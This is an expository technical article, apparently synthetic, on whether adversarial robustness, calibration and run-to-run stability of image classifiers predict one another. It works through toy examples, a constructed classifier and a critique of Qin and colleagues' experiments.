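# Adversarial robustness, calibration and stability: does one predict another?

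## What robustness, calibration and stability measure

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by the animal in them. Engineers usually judge one by its accuracy, the share of test inputs it gets right. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can differ in adversarial robustness (how small a change to an input flips the answer), calibration (whether the probabilities they output match how often they are right) and stability (whether a second training run produces the same probabilities). Researchers mostly studied these properties separately until *Improving Uncertainty Estimates through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reported that images for which a small change easily flips the answer also tend to have badly calibrated and unstable predictions. Whether one property predicts another depends a good deal on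 how each is defined.

### From an image to an answer

Take a toy image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and a classifier that chooses between cat, dog and fox. It computes one score per class:

cat = 5x₁ + 12x₂ − 6.5
 
dog = 2x₁ + 8x₂ − 4
 
fox = 0

With both pixels at 0.5 the scores are 2, 1 and 0. A neural network reaches its scores through many layers of such sums with simple non-linear steps between them, but the procedure afterwards is the same. A function called softmax turns the scores z (also known as logits) into probabilities:

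pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, cat, and the confidence is that probability, 0.67. Suppose the picture does show a cat.

### Moving the input

The adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters its predicted class. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wrote it as

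Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ such that class(x + r) ≠ class(x)

where r is the change and ‖r‖ its size, here the ordinary straight-line length (the ℓ2 norm). For a classifier as simple as the toy one they also gave the exact answer: for each rival class, divide the gap in scores by the length of the difference between the two sets of weights, and take the smallest result. Dog trails cat by 1, and the weights differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, so the boundary with dog lies 0.2 away. Fox trails by 2, but the weights differ by (5, 12), of length 13, and that boundary lies only 0.154 away. The adversarial distance is therefore 0.154, and the image becomes a fox before it becomes a dog, although dog had the higher probability. A different ruler gives a different number. If size means the largest change to any one pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), the distance is 2/17, or 0.118.

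Deep networks allow no such exact calculation. DeepFool, one of the search procedures researchers call attacks, repeats the linear calculation step by step. Any change an attack returns flips the answer, so its size is an upper bound on the true minimum, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Frontiers*. The bound can be loose. With DeepFool, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found average changes about five times smaller than those from an earlier one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. In practice, an adversarial distance is always the one found by a particular attack.

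The definition contains no true label. An image that a network firmly misclassifies can have a large adversarial distance, because the distance concerns a change of answer, right or wrong. Labels come in with robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified when an attacker may change each by up to a fixed budget ε:

ρ(ε) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[dᵢ > ε]

N is the number of test inputs, and dᵢ is the smallest change that makes the answer to input i wrong, which is zero if the answer is already wrong. The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The cat image counts towards robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1 but not at 0.2. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with fixed budgets. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the budgets are 8/255 for the largest change to any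 one pixel value and 0.5 for the straight-line length of the change. An early leader classified 92.23% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 66.56% under attack at the 8/255 budget. Attacks can miss a change that would have worked, so the 66.56% is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Testing at a single budget can also mislead. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places in the straight-line distance ranking. One model may be more robust than another at small budgets but less robust at larger ones, so a claim that it is "more robust" holds for a stated budget and distance measure.

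The usual way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed as two nested problems:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the probability of the true label y shrinks, and θ stands for the network's weights. The inner problem is an attack that finds the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer problem is ordinary training on the altered images. In practice, the attack takes repeated small steps along the gradient of the loss and pulls the image back within the budget whenever a step leaves it. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack. Because the procedure optimizes the loss, it can change the probabilities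 as well as the class boundaries, but the formula doesn't determine how it will affect calibration.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its rate of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right. Formally, the probability of a correct answer given confidence p should equal p, for every p. No finite test set can check that at every value, so researchers sort predictions into groups of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

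ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − mean confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in group m and n the total. Ten invented predictions, the cat image among them at 0.67, are enough to do it by hand.

| Confidence group | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.45 right, 0.55 right | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.67 right, 0.70 wrong, 0.73 right, 0.78 wrong | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.4 |
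| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.90 right, 0.94 right, 0.97 wrong, 0.99 right | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.4 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.268. The classifier is underconfident in the lowest group, where it is right more often than its confidence implies, and overconfident in the other two. Across all ten predictions, average confidence (0.768) is only 0.068 above accuracy (0.70), because underconfidence in the lowest group partly cancels overconfidence in the others. The ECE is larger because it adds the sizes of the gaps regardless of their direction. With so few cases, a single prediction can change the ECE substantially. If the prediction at 0.45 had been wrong, the gap in the lowest group would be zero and the ECE would be 0.168. Guo and colleagues used 15 groups and far larger test sets, and typically found values between 4% and 10%.

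For the cat image alone, accuracy is 1 and the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.33. If the answer had been wrong, the gap would have been 0.67. We cannot judge from either gap whether 0.67 was the right confidence, because calibration is a property of predictions over a population of inputs, and measuring it requires true labels.

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides every score by one number T before the softmax. Engineers choose the T that makes the true labels most probable on labelled examples kept out of training. With T = 2, the cat image's scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, and its confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the scores never changes, so every predicted class stays the same. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes.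 Calibration can therefore improve more than tenfold without changing robustness, because no class boundary moves and the true adversarial distance of every image stays the same (0.154 for the cat).

### Two senses of stability

Run-to-run stability concerns what happens when engineers train the same network again. Training involves chance: the starting weights are random, and so is the order in which the network sees its examples. Qin and colleagues measure the effect as a variance over M independently trained models and N inputs:

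σ² = 1/(M − 1) × (1/N) × Σₘ Σᵢ (pₘ,ᵢ − p̄ᵢ)²

where pₘ,ᵢ is model m's predicted probability for input i and p̄ᵢ the average of that probability over the models. If three runs give the image a cat probability of 0.67, 0.55 and 0.79, the mean is 0.67 and the variance (0 + 0.0144 + 0.0144)/2 = 0.0144, a standard deviation of 0.12. All three runs still output "cat". A low variance is no sign of a correct answer either, since the formula has no label in it, and models that agree on a mistake count as perfectly stable.

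A coarser measure is churn, the share of inputs on which two models predict different classes. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 five times. Accuracy varied little (91.66% ± 0.12), but two runs disagreed on 7.96% of the test images on average. Starting every run from the same weights reduced churn to 5.74%. Also fixing the order of the examples eliminated churn on CPUs but left 3.7% on GPUs, whose arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. Churn cannot exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, but accuracy does not determine it below that limit.

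Small differences in accuracy between runs are a poor substitute for these measures. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that some random seeds reach above 95% accuracy when the average is 94.42%, and attributes nearly all of the difference to the limited size of the test set. The choice of test examples also affects measured churn, which varied by 5.6 percentage points for one method on one dataset in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026).

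The literature also calls a model stable when a slight change to the input produces only a slight change in the output distribution. This is perturbation stability, and it involves a single trained model. The standard tool is the Lipschitz constant, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review at length. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K ‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v,

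so K caps the change in output per unit of change in input. For the toy classifier's scores K is about 15.4. Luo and colleagues show that softmax has a constant of ½, which means that the probabilities can move at most half as fast as the scores.

Perturbation stability is tied to robustness partly by definition. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) shows that the predicted class cannot change if the input moves by less than the gap between the top two scores divided by √2 × K, where K is the Lipschitz constant. For the cat image, that distance is 1/(1.414 × 15.4), or 0.046, and the true distance to an adversarial example is 0.154. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) applies the same reasoning to a constant that need only hold near one input. A Lipschitz constant therefore gives a lower bound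 on the adversarial distance, while a successful attack gives an upper bound. A large K does not prove that an input is easy to attack, because K describes the worst direction and the nearest boundary may lie in another. Still, some correlation between perturbation stability and robustness is built in, so finding one is less informative than it may seem. No such inequality links run-to-run variance to robustness, because that variance does not depend on distances between inputs.

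### What it means for one property to predict another

Adversarial distance is a property of the input space and is defined only relative to a chosen measure of distance between inputs. Expected calibration error (ECE) and run-to-run variance are properties of the output space. ECE is computed from predicted probabilities and labels, while run-to-run variance needs only the probabilities. Perturbation stability involves both spaces.

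| Measure | Distance between inputs | True labels | Several trained models | Has a value for one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial distance | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Robust accuracy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ECE | No | Yes | No | No |
| Run-to-run variance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Perturbation stability | Yes, and one between outputs | No | No | Yes |

The last column limits which comparisons a researcher can make. Adversarial distance and run-to-run variance both have a value for every image, so a researcher can plot one against the other directly. Calibration has no value for a single image, so comparing it with adversarial distance requires ranking the images by that distance, dividing the ranking into groups and computing an ECE for each group.

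Both procedures rank inputs within one model. This example-level comparison tests the weakest sense of "predicts", that the images a trained network is easily attacked on are also the ones where its probabilities are less trustworthy. A model-level claim compares whole networks and says that those with higher robust accuracy also have lower ECE. It does not follow from the example-level claim. For example, one network might have an ECE of 2% on the images that are hard to attack and 6% on the easy ones, while a more robust network has 5% and 9%. Within each network the easily attacked images are worse calibrated, but the more robust network is the worse calibrated of the two. Comparisons between models can also mislead because one network's scores may be larger than another's throughout. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends temperature scaling partly for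 this reason, since it removes an overall difference in confidence that can hide other trends.

"Predicts" can also mean that changing one property changes the other. Engineers would most like to know this, but rankings cannot establish it. For example, unusual photographs might be both easy to attack and badly calibrated because they are unusual. A defence that moved the class boundaries away from them could then leave their confidence as wrong as before. An effect may also run in only one direction. Temperature scaling repairs calibration without changing adversarial distance, but adversarial training might still affect calibration. The following sections test each of these meanings, beginning with a classifier simple enough to work through exactly.

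## A constructed classifier in which the properties separate

For a simple invented classifier, we can calculate adversarial distance, calibration and stability exactly and see whether any of them determines another. The classifier's input is a single number x, equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 to 1. It predicts the positive class when x is above zero and the negative class when x is below. The labels are noisy, so the prediction is right with probability 1/2 + |x|/2, which rises from 1/2 at zero to 1 at either end.

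An attacker changes the answer by moving x across zero, so the adversarial distance is |x|. The classifier is right on 75% of inputs. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can flip every input within 0.1 of zero. The robust accuracy is therefore 69.75%, the share of all inputs that are correctly classified and farther than 0.1 from zero. These results follow from the boundary and the labels, so we can still choose the confidence freely.

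### Three confidence functions, one boundary

Suppose three versions of the classifier share the boundary at zero and differ only in the confidence they attach to the answer:

matched: 1/2 + |x|/2

steep: sigmoid(10|x|)

shallow: sigmoid(|x|)

Here sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is what softmax becomes when there are two classes whose scores differ by s. Because we know the accuracy at every x, we can compute ECE without grouping the predictions, by the definition that Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, give: the average gap between a prediction and the true rate among all inputs that receive exactly that prediction. The matched version has an ECE of zero, and its confidence is right at every distance. For the other two, with r standing for the distance |x|,

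steep: ∫₀¹ sigmoid(10r) dr − 3/4 = 0.931 − 0.750 = 0.181
 
shallow: 3/4 − ∫₀¹ sigmoid(r) dr = 0.750 − 0.620 = 0.130

The steep version is overconfident at almost every adversarial distance, and the shallow one is underconfident. Their calibration gaps vary with that distance in very different ways. In the table, a plus sign marks overconfidence.

| Adversarial distance | Accuracy | Steep: confidence | Steep: gap | Shallow: confidence | Shallow: gap |
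|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.620 | +0.095 | 0.512 | −0.013 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.922 | +0.297 | 0.562 | −0.063 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.775 | 0.996 | +0.221 | 0.634 | −0.141 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.975 | 1.000 | +0.025 | 0.721 | −0.254 |

For the steep version the relation is a hump. Confidence and accuracy both start at one half on the boundary and both end near 1, but confidence rises much faster in between, and the gap peaks at 0.30 at a distance of about 0.29. A researcher who looked only at inputs beyond that point would report that easily attacked inputs are worse calibrated, and one who looked only at the nearest inputs would report the opposite. (The hump resembles an exception that Qin and colleagues found on ImageNet, where the most easily attacked images were relatively well calibrated.)

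For the shallow version the relation is reversed, and the inputs hardest to attack have the worst calibration. Something similar may occur in real networks. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) groups inputs by margin, the gap between the top two scores, and reports that high-margin groups tended to be more underconfident even at comparable confidence. Margin also correlated with adversarial robustness (r = 0.68). The two results suggest a reversed relation, though neither directly measures calibration against distance.

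The example also shows that a whole model's robust accuracy does not determine its calibration. All three versions have the same robust accuracy at every budget (69.75% at a budget of 0.1), but their ECEs are 0, 0.18 and 0.13.

A version that reports 0.75 for every input has an ECE of zero, since it is right on 75% of them. Yet it is overconfident by 0.225 in the nearest tenth of inputs and underconfident by 0.225 in the farthest tenth. If the confidence instead rises slightly with distance, from 0.7499 to 0.7501, every distance has its own confidence and the ECE jumps to 0.125. Błasiok and colleagues illustrate the same jump with two inputs, one labelled 0 and the other 1. Predicting 1/2 for both gives an ECE of zero, while predicting slightly less for one and slightly more for the other gives almost 1/2. Large errors at particular distances can therefore cancel and leave an overall ECE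 near zero. Computing ECE separately for each distance group may reveal them.

### Changing one property and leaving another alone

The three versions are special cases of a general construction. Simple operations on any classifier, with any number of inputs and classes, change one property and always leave another unchanged.

Temperature scaling changes this classifier's calibration but leaves the distance to the decision boundary at |x| for every temperature. The steep version has the score 10x, and dividing that by a temperature of 10 gives x, the score of the shallow version. Fitting the temperature to labelled examples would give about 3.85, which cuts the ECE of the steep version from 0.181 to 0.027. No single temperature brings the ECE to zero, because the matched function is not a sigmoid of a multiple of x. An attack on a rescaled model can overestimate the distance, even though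 the true distance is unchanged.

The same invariance holds for guaranteed distances in deep networks. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) train networks under an explicit cap on the Lipschitz constant. The guaranteed distance depends on the ratio of the margin to that constant, and dividing the scores by T divides both by T, so the guarantee stays the same. Two of their CIFAR-10 networks were similarly well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.79% and 1.17%, but their accuracy under attack at a straight-line budget of 0.5 was 43% and 53% respectively. They had trained the more robust network with a loss that requires larger margins, and it was less accurate on unaltered images (77% against 87%).

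We can also keep the model and change only the test labels. If the labels agree with every prediction of the matched version, it is underconfident by 0.475 in the nearest tenth of inputs and by 0.025 in the farthest. If the labels are coin tosses, it is overconfident by 0.025 in the nearest tenth and by 0.475 in the farthest. The ECE is 0.25 in both cases, but the easily attacked inputs are the worst calibrated in the first case and the best calibrated in the second. The model's adversarial distances and run-to-run variance stay the same because we use the new labels only to evaluate the finished model. Retraining on them could produce a different model.

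The remaining operation is a change of input coordinates. Let u = 10x when x is above zero and u = x otherwise, and let the classifier first convert u back to x. Every input keeps its prediction, confidence and label, so the ECE stays the same. If every retrained model includes the same conversion, the run-to-run variance stays the same too. But distances on the positive side grow tenfold. The input x = 0.1 was much easier to attack than x = −0.9, but in the new coordinates it is harder to attack, because it lies 1 unit from the boundary and the other input lies 0.9 units away.

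*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) makes the corresponding point about gradients. Invertible preprocessing, such as standardizing the features, can greatly change the size of a function's gradient at each point without changing its predictions, so a small gradient means little until someone has justified the choice of input space. The paper also cites work in which shifting an image by one to four pixels changed it by a large straight-line distance, which suggests that this standard measure is debatable even for photographs. Most calibration measures avoid these problems because, as Błasiok and colleagues observe, they never use the inputs themselves.

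| Operation | Adversarial distance | ECE | Run-to-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Same | Can change | Can change |
| New test labels | Same | Can change | Same |
| New input coordinates, model adjusted to match | Can change | Same | Same |

Run-to-run variance can also change while distance and ECE stay fixed. The classifier above might come from a procedure that returns it on every run, or from one that puts the boundary in a different place each time.

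Therefore, none of these properties implies another for all classifiers and all data. If researchers find a correlation in trained networks, it must depend on something else, such as how training sets the size of the scores, how often the network errs near its boundaries, or the convention of measuring distance in pixel values. Such a correlation can be real and useful, but it won't necessarily hold for a different training method or dataset.

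### What a Lipschitz constant guarantees

The Lipschitz bound on adversarial distance does link it to confidence. With two classes, let s(x) be the difference between their scores. The answer changes where s crosses zero, and the confidence is sigmoid(|s|), so |s| equals logit(confidence), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). If L is the Lipschitz constant of s, the input lies at least |s|/L from the boundary:

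adversarial distance ≥ logit(confidence) / L

A confidence of 0.99 corresponds to a score of 4.60, so with L = 10 the input is at least 0.46 from the boundary. The argument also works with more than two classes. The runner-up's probability is at most 1 − confidence, so the gap between the top two scores is at least logit(confidence). Dividing logit(confidence) by √2 × L gives a valid bound on the distance, though a weaker one than the actual gap would give.

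The inequality does not constrain calibration. For the steep version, L is exactly 10 and the bound equals the true distance, so the input with confidence 0.99 lies 0.46 from zero. The classifier is right only 73% of the time there, so it is overconfident by 0.26 even though its confidence predicts the distance perfectly. Low confidence does not imply a short distance either, because the bound is then close to zero and the true distance may be anything above it.

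A single L for the whole input space can also make the bound useless. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, prove a version that looks only at the neighbourhood of one input. To change the answer from class c to class j, the attacker has to bring the gap between their scores down to zero. The change in that gap is the sum of its slope along the path, which cannot exceed the length of the path times the steepest slope on it. Searching for the steepest slope within a radius R gives a guarantee that is valid only up to R, so they choose the R that gives the best result:

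distance ≥ max over R of min { gap / steepest slope within R, R }

with the smallest value over all rival classes. For linear scores the bound is exact.

The version that reports 0.75 everywhere shows why a local bound helps. Its score is −1.10 on the negative side and 1.10 on the positive side. Suppose it climbs between them on a ramp from x = −0.01 to x = 0.01. The slope on the ramp is 110, so the global bound at x = 0.5 is only 0.01. The score is flat within 0.49 of that input, so the local bound is 0.49, almost the true distance of 0.5. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier is similar, roughly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between classes. In their experiments, local estimates of the slope were up to eight times smaller than global ones. The perfectly calibrated matched version has no finite L, because its score, ln((1 + x)/(1 − x)), becomes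 infinitely steep towards the ends. Its local bound at x = 0.5 is about 0.245, half the true distance.

We can also turn the inequality around, which gives a ceiling on confidence:

confidence ≤ sigmoid(L × adversarial distance)

This explains the hump. Close to the boundary, the steep version cannot be confident, so it cannot be very overconfident either as long as it is right at least half the time. For a deep network with a very large L, this limit on confidence is too loose to matter in practice, and the network can be confidently wrong on images very close to the boundary.

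When L is small, the ceiling forces underconfidence on inputs that the classifier gets right. The shallow version is the most confident classifier possible with L = 1 and a boundary at zero. At x = 1 it reports 0.73 and is always right. Chiron and colleagues found the same effect when they trained CIFAR-10 networks with different caps:

| Cap on L | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ECE | Direction |
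|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 23.0% | Underconfident |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 13.5% | Underconfident |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 1.6% | Slightly overconfident |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 5.5% | Overconfident |

Raising the cap from 4 to 32 improved calibration but reduced robustness, and raising it from 32 to 128 worsened both. A comparison of only two of these networks could therefore suggest either that the properties conflict or that they go together. Unlike temperature scaling, a cap during training also moves the class boundaries. The finished L = 1 network was best calibrated when its scores were multiplied by about 1.85, but among networks trained with a cap from the start, calibration was best at a cap of about 32. Chiron and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the L = 1 network's much lower accuracy, because a less accurate network must be less confident to be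 well calibrated.

Lipschitz constants can also be used to bound changes in calibration. *CalCErt* (2026) does this for medical image classifiers by estimating locally how fast confidence can change when an attacker alters the input. It notes that for some architectures the constants are so large that the guarantee is vacuous. Such a guarantee also does not cover accuracy, since a model may stay well calibrated on altered images that it misclassifies. Nor does a model that keeps its correct answers necessarily stay calibrated.

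### If retraining moves the boundary

Under a simple assumption about training, an input's adversarial distance determines whether its class can change between runs. Suppose each run produces a classifier that predicts the sign of x − b, where b varies from run to run but always lies between −t and t. Only inputs within t of zero can then change class. If t is 0.1 and b is uniformly distributed over its range, a tenth of the inputs can change class, and two runs disagree on 3.3% of inputs on average.

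The link between adversarial distance and stability is less consistent for predicted probabilities. When the steep version's score becomes 10(x − b), the standard deviation of the predicted probability across runs is 0.138 for an input at zero and only about 0.004 for one at 0.5, so the easily attacked inputs are far less stable. With the shallow version's score, x − b, the two figures are 0.0144 and 0.0136. The boundary moves just as much and the same inputs change class, but the variance hardly depends on distance. A correlation between adversarial distance and run-to-run variance therefore reflects the scale of the scores as well as the movement of the boundary, and temperature scaling can nearly erase it.

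The assumption is doubtful for deep networks, which have many boundaries that don't necessarily move together. A network may also give its top two classes nearly equal scores across a region far from any boundary. A small change in those scores can then change the predicted class across the whole region, even though no small change to an input there would change its prediction.

Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) studied a practical case of this in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*. A counterfactual is an altered input that receives a different answer, such as a version of a rejected loan application that the model would accept. Finding the smallest such alteration is mathematically the same problem as finding an adversarial example. The advice is of little use to an applicant if the bank retrains its model and the altered application then fails. Earlier work had recommended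 larger alterations, reasoning that they end up farther past the boundary. Black and colleagues show that this reasoning works for linear models, which have one boundary, but that in a network with even one hidden layer, moving away from the nearest boundary can bring an input closer to another.

They tested this on six tabular datasets. For each dataset, they trained 100 more networks with new random seeds and another 100 with one training example removed from each network's data. On a dataset of epileptic seizure recordings, 94% of the counterfactuals from one common attack failed in the retrained networks. The size of the alteration explained 17% of the variation in failure rates on one dataset and 6% or less on the other five. That size is the distance from the original input, not from the boundary, so the figures do not directly measure how well adversarial distance predicts stability.

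Searching for altered inputs with high confidence and a low local Lipschitz constant worked better. With new random seeds, this reduced the failure rate from 94% to 16% on the seizure data and from 61% to 12% on a German credit dataset. The bound on adversarial distance uses the same two quantities, so inputs that the bound guarantees are far from every boundary probably tend to be stable under retraining. The supporting theorem is narrower than the experiments because it covers only retraining of a network's last layer. It also limits only how much the local gradients change, which does not strictly rule out a change of answer.

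## Easily attacked images are often badly calibrated and unstable

Adversarial distance, calibration and stability need not go together, so whether they do in trained networks is a question for experiment. Qin and colleagues, four researchers at Google, tested this and published two versions of their paper, both reporting the same trend. The June 2020 version covers four datasets and gives calibration and stability equal weight. The NeurIPS 2021 version, retitled *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, drops one dataset (SVHN, photographs of house numbers) and puts calibration first, with stability as a further finding.

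### Ten groups of test images

The networks were trained without any defence against attacks. All of them were convolutional networks, which build up their scores from small overlapping patches of the image.

| Dataset | Classes | Network | Accuracy | Test images per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-29 | 91.4% | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | WRN-28-10 | 79.2% | 1,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 2,500 |

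For SVHN they used a simpler network with seven convolutional layers.

They measured adversarial distance with an attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017. In its simplest form it looks for the change δ that minimizes

‖δ‖² + c × max(gap(x + δ), 0)

where the gap is the score of the original answer minus the highest score of any other class. The second term is a penalty that disappears once the answer flips. If c is too small, the attack settles for a tiny change that flips nothing, and if c is too large, it flips the answer with a bigger change than it needed. The attack therefore tries several values of c and keeps the smallest change that worked. Qin and colleagues allowed three rounds of this search with up to 500 steps each, and the attack succeeded on every image. Three rounds make a coarse search, so some of the distances may be well above the true minimum and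 some images may be in the wrong group. Random errors of that sort would blur a trend rather than create one.

They then ranked the test images by distance, split the ranking into ten equal groups, and computed each group's accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and run-to-run variance (over five networks, for example).

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, accuracy and confidence were both higher in the groups of images that were harder to attack. The networks were overconfident in every group, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was generally widest for the easily attacked images. ECE was close to zero for the images that were hardest to attack. The easily attacked images also had much higher variance on all three datasets.

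On ImageNet, the most easily attacked tenth of images was relatively well calibrated, although the general trend held over the other groups. Qin and colleagues suggest that the cause of this exception may be the larger training set and less overfitting, but they did not test this. The three experiments also differ in network, image size and number of classes. ImageNet has more training images than the set they used for CIFAR-10 (about 1.28 million against 45,000), but fewer per class (about 1,300 against 4,500). Low accuracy alone does not explain the exception, since the CIFAR-100 network was nearly as inaccurate and did not show it.

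Near-ties between two classes could also explain the dip. In the constructed classifier with steep confidence, the gap shrank right beside the boundary, where confidence has to drop. If the lowest tenth of ImageNet is mostly near-ties and the lowest tenth of CIFAR-10 is not, the same dip would appear without any difference in overfitting. Splitting the lowest CIFAR-10 group into finer slices would help decide between the two explanations, though with 1,000 images the slices would be small.

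### The explanation from the decision boundary

Qin and colleagues expected easily attacked images to be badly calibrated. An image with a small adversarial distance lies close to the decision boundary, where a model ought to be less confident, but deep networks are often overconfident even there. In 2020 Qin and colleagues still called the link surprising, because robustness is "measured over the input domain" while calibration and stability are "measured over the output space".

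The weak step in the argument is the claim that a model should be unsure near its decision boundary. Adversarial changes are usually too small for a person to notice, so a photograph very close to the boundary in pixel distance can still clearly show a cat, which makes a confidence of 0.99 in "cat" appropriate. The argument works because these networks are, empirically, wrong more often on easily attacked images. The rise in accuracy from group to group is arguably the most informative part of the experiment. Overconfidence turns that rise into a trend in ECE, but an underconfident network with the same accuracies could show the opposite trend.

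Predictions near the boundary can be unstable without being overconfident. In the constructed classifier, retraining changed the answers there regardless of the classifier's confidence. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) makes a related point about classifiers with a decision threshold of 0.5. Small shifts in their estimated probabilities can flip individual decisions without worsening the overall calibration error. Suppose a bank's model gives each of a hundred loan applicants a 0.51 chance of repaying, and after retraining gives each of them 0.49. If fifty of them repay, the model is off by 0.01 both times, yet every decision has changed. The two trends that Qin and colleagues found therefore need separate explanations, even if the boundary contributes to both.

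### What accuracy and confidence could produce by themselves

Accuracy limits how badly calibrated an overconfident group can be. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so

mean confidence − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

The average gap is at most 0.01 at 99% accuracy but can reach 0.4 at 60%. ECE may be somewhat larger, because underconfident predictions also add to it. Overconfident predictions contribute at most 1 − accuracy, and in a group that is overconfident on average, underconfident predictions contribute no more than that. The ECE of such a group is therefore at most twice its error rate. If a network classifies nearly all of its hard-to-attack images correctly, as it probably does on CIFAR-10, their ECE must be close to zero.

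Variance has a similar ceiling. Let p be the probability that one run gives to a certain class, and p̄ its average over runs. Since p lies between 0 and 1, p² is never larger than p, and

variance = average of p² − p̄² ≤ p̄ − p̄² = p̄(1 − p̄)

which is 0.24 when the average is 0.6 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. (The formula that Qin and colleagues use divides by the number of runs minus one, which raises the ceiling by a quarter for five runs.)

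A hypothetical network illustrates how large this effect could be. Its overall accuracy is 91.4%, the same as the paper's CIFAR-10 network, and its errors become rarer as adversarial distance increases. Its predicted error rate is half the actual rate in every group, so its relative calibration error is the same on easily attacked images as on others. The table shows five of the ten groups.

| Group (1 is easiest to attack) | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Ceiling on variance |
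|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.890 | 0.945 | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 0.965 | 0.983 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

From the first group to the last, the gap falls by a factor of 100 and the upper bound on variance by a factor of 80. A chart of these numbers would look much like the trend that Qin and colleagues describe, even though adversarial distance here adds no information beyond the network's error rate.

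As confidence rises, variance may fall even faster than its ceiling. Suppose retraining shifts the difference between the top two scores by a random amount whose typical size, τ, is the same for every image. With two classes, a small shift in this difference changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much, so the variance of the probability is roughly τ²p²(1 − p)². That is almost 600 times larger at a probability of 0.6 than at 0.99. The easily attacked images would look far less stable even if retraining had disturbed the scores of all images equally. Comparing the variance of the score differences, rather than of the probabilities, would show whether the disturbance was equal.

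Chance also pushes ECE in the same direction. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.6, its observed accuracy will differ from 0.6 by about 0.04 on average, because the sample is small. At confidence 0.99, the average difference is about 0.007. A group of 1,000 images split over several confidence levels will therefore have some ECE even if its calibration is perfect, and more when accuracy is middling. This effect cannot explain why confidence was above accuracy in all ten groups, but it exaggerates the differences in ECE between them.

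None of these arguments proves that the trends are by-products of accuracy and confidence. A high ceiling allows a large gap but doesn't cause one. In the ImageNet exception, accuracy also rose with distance, so the most easily attacked group had the highest ceiling, yet its calibration was relatively good.

The published results do not separate the possibilities. Qin and colleagues call the correlation between robustness and calibration significant, but they give no correlation coefficient and no comparison with accuracy or confidence held fixed. They do explain why confidence would be a poor way to rank training images, since an overfitted network gives nearly all of them a confidence close to 100%. On test images, which the experiment used, confidence varies much more, so this objection is much weaker. Whether confidence would work as well as their attack matters a good deal in practice,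 because confidence requires no extra computation and the attack takes up to 1,500 steps per image.

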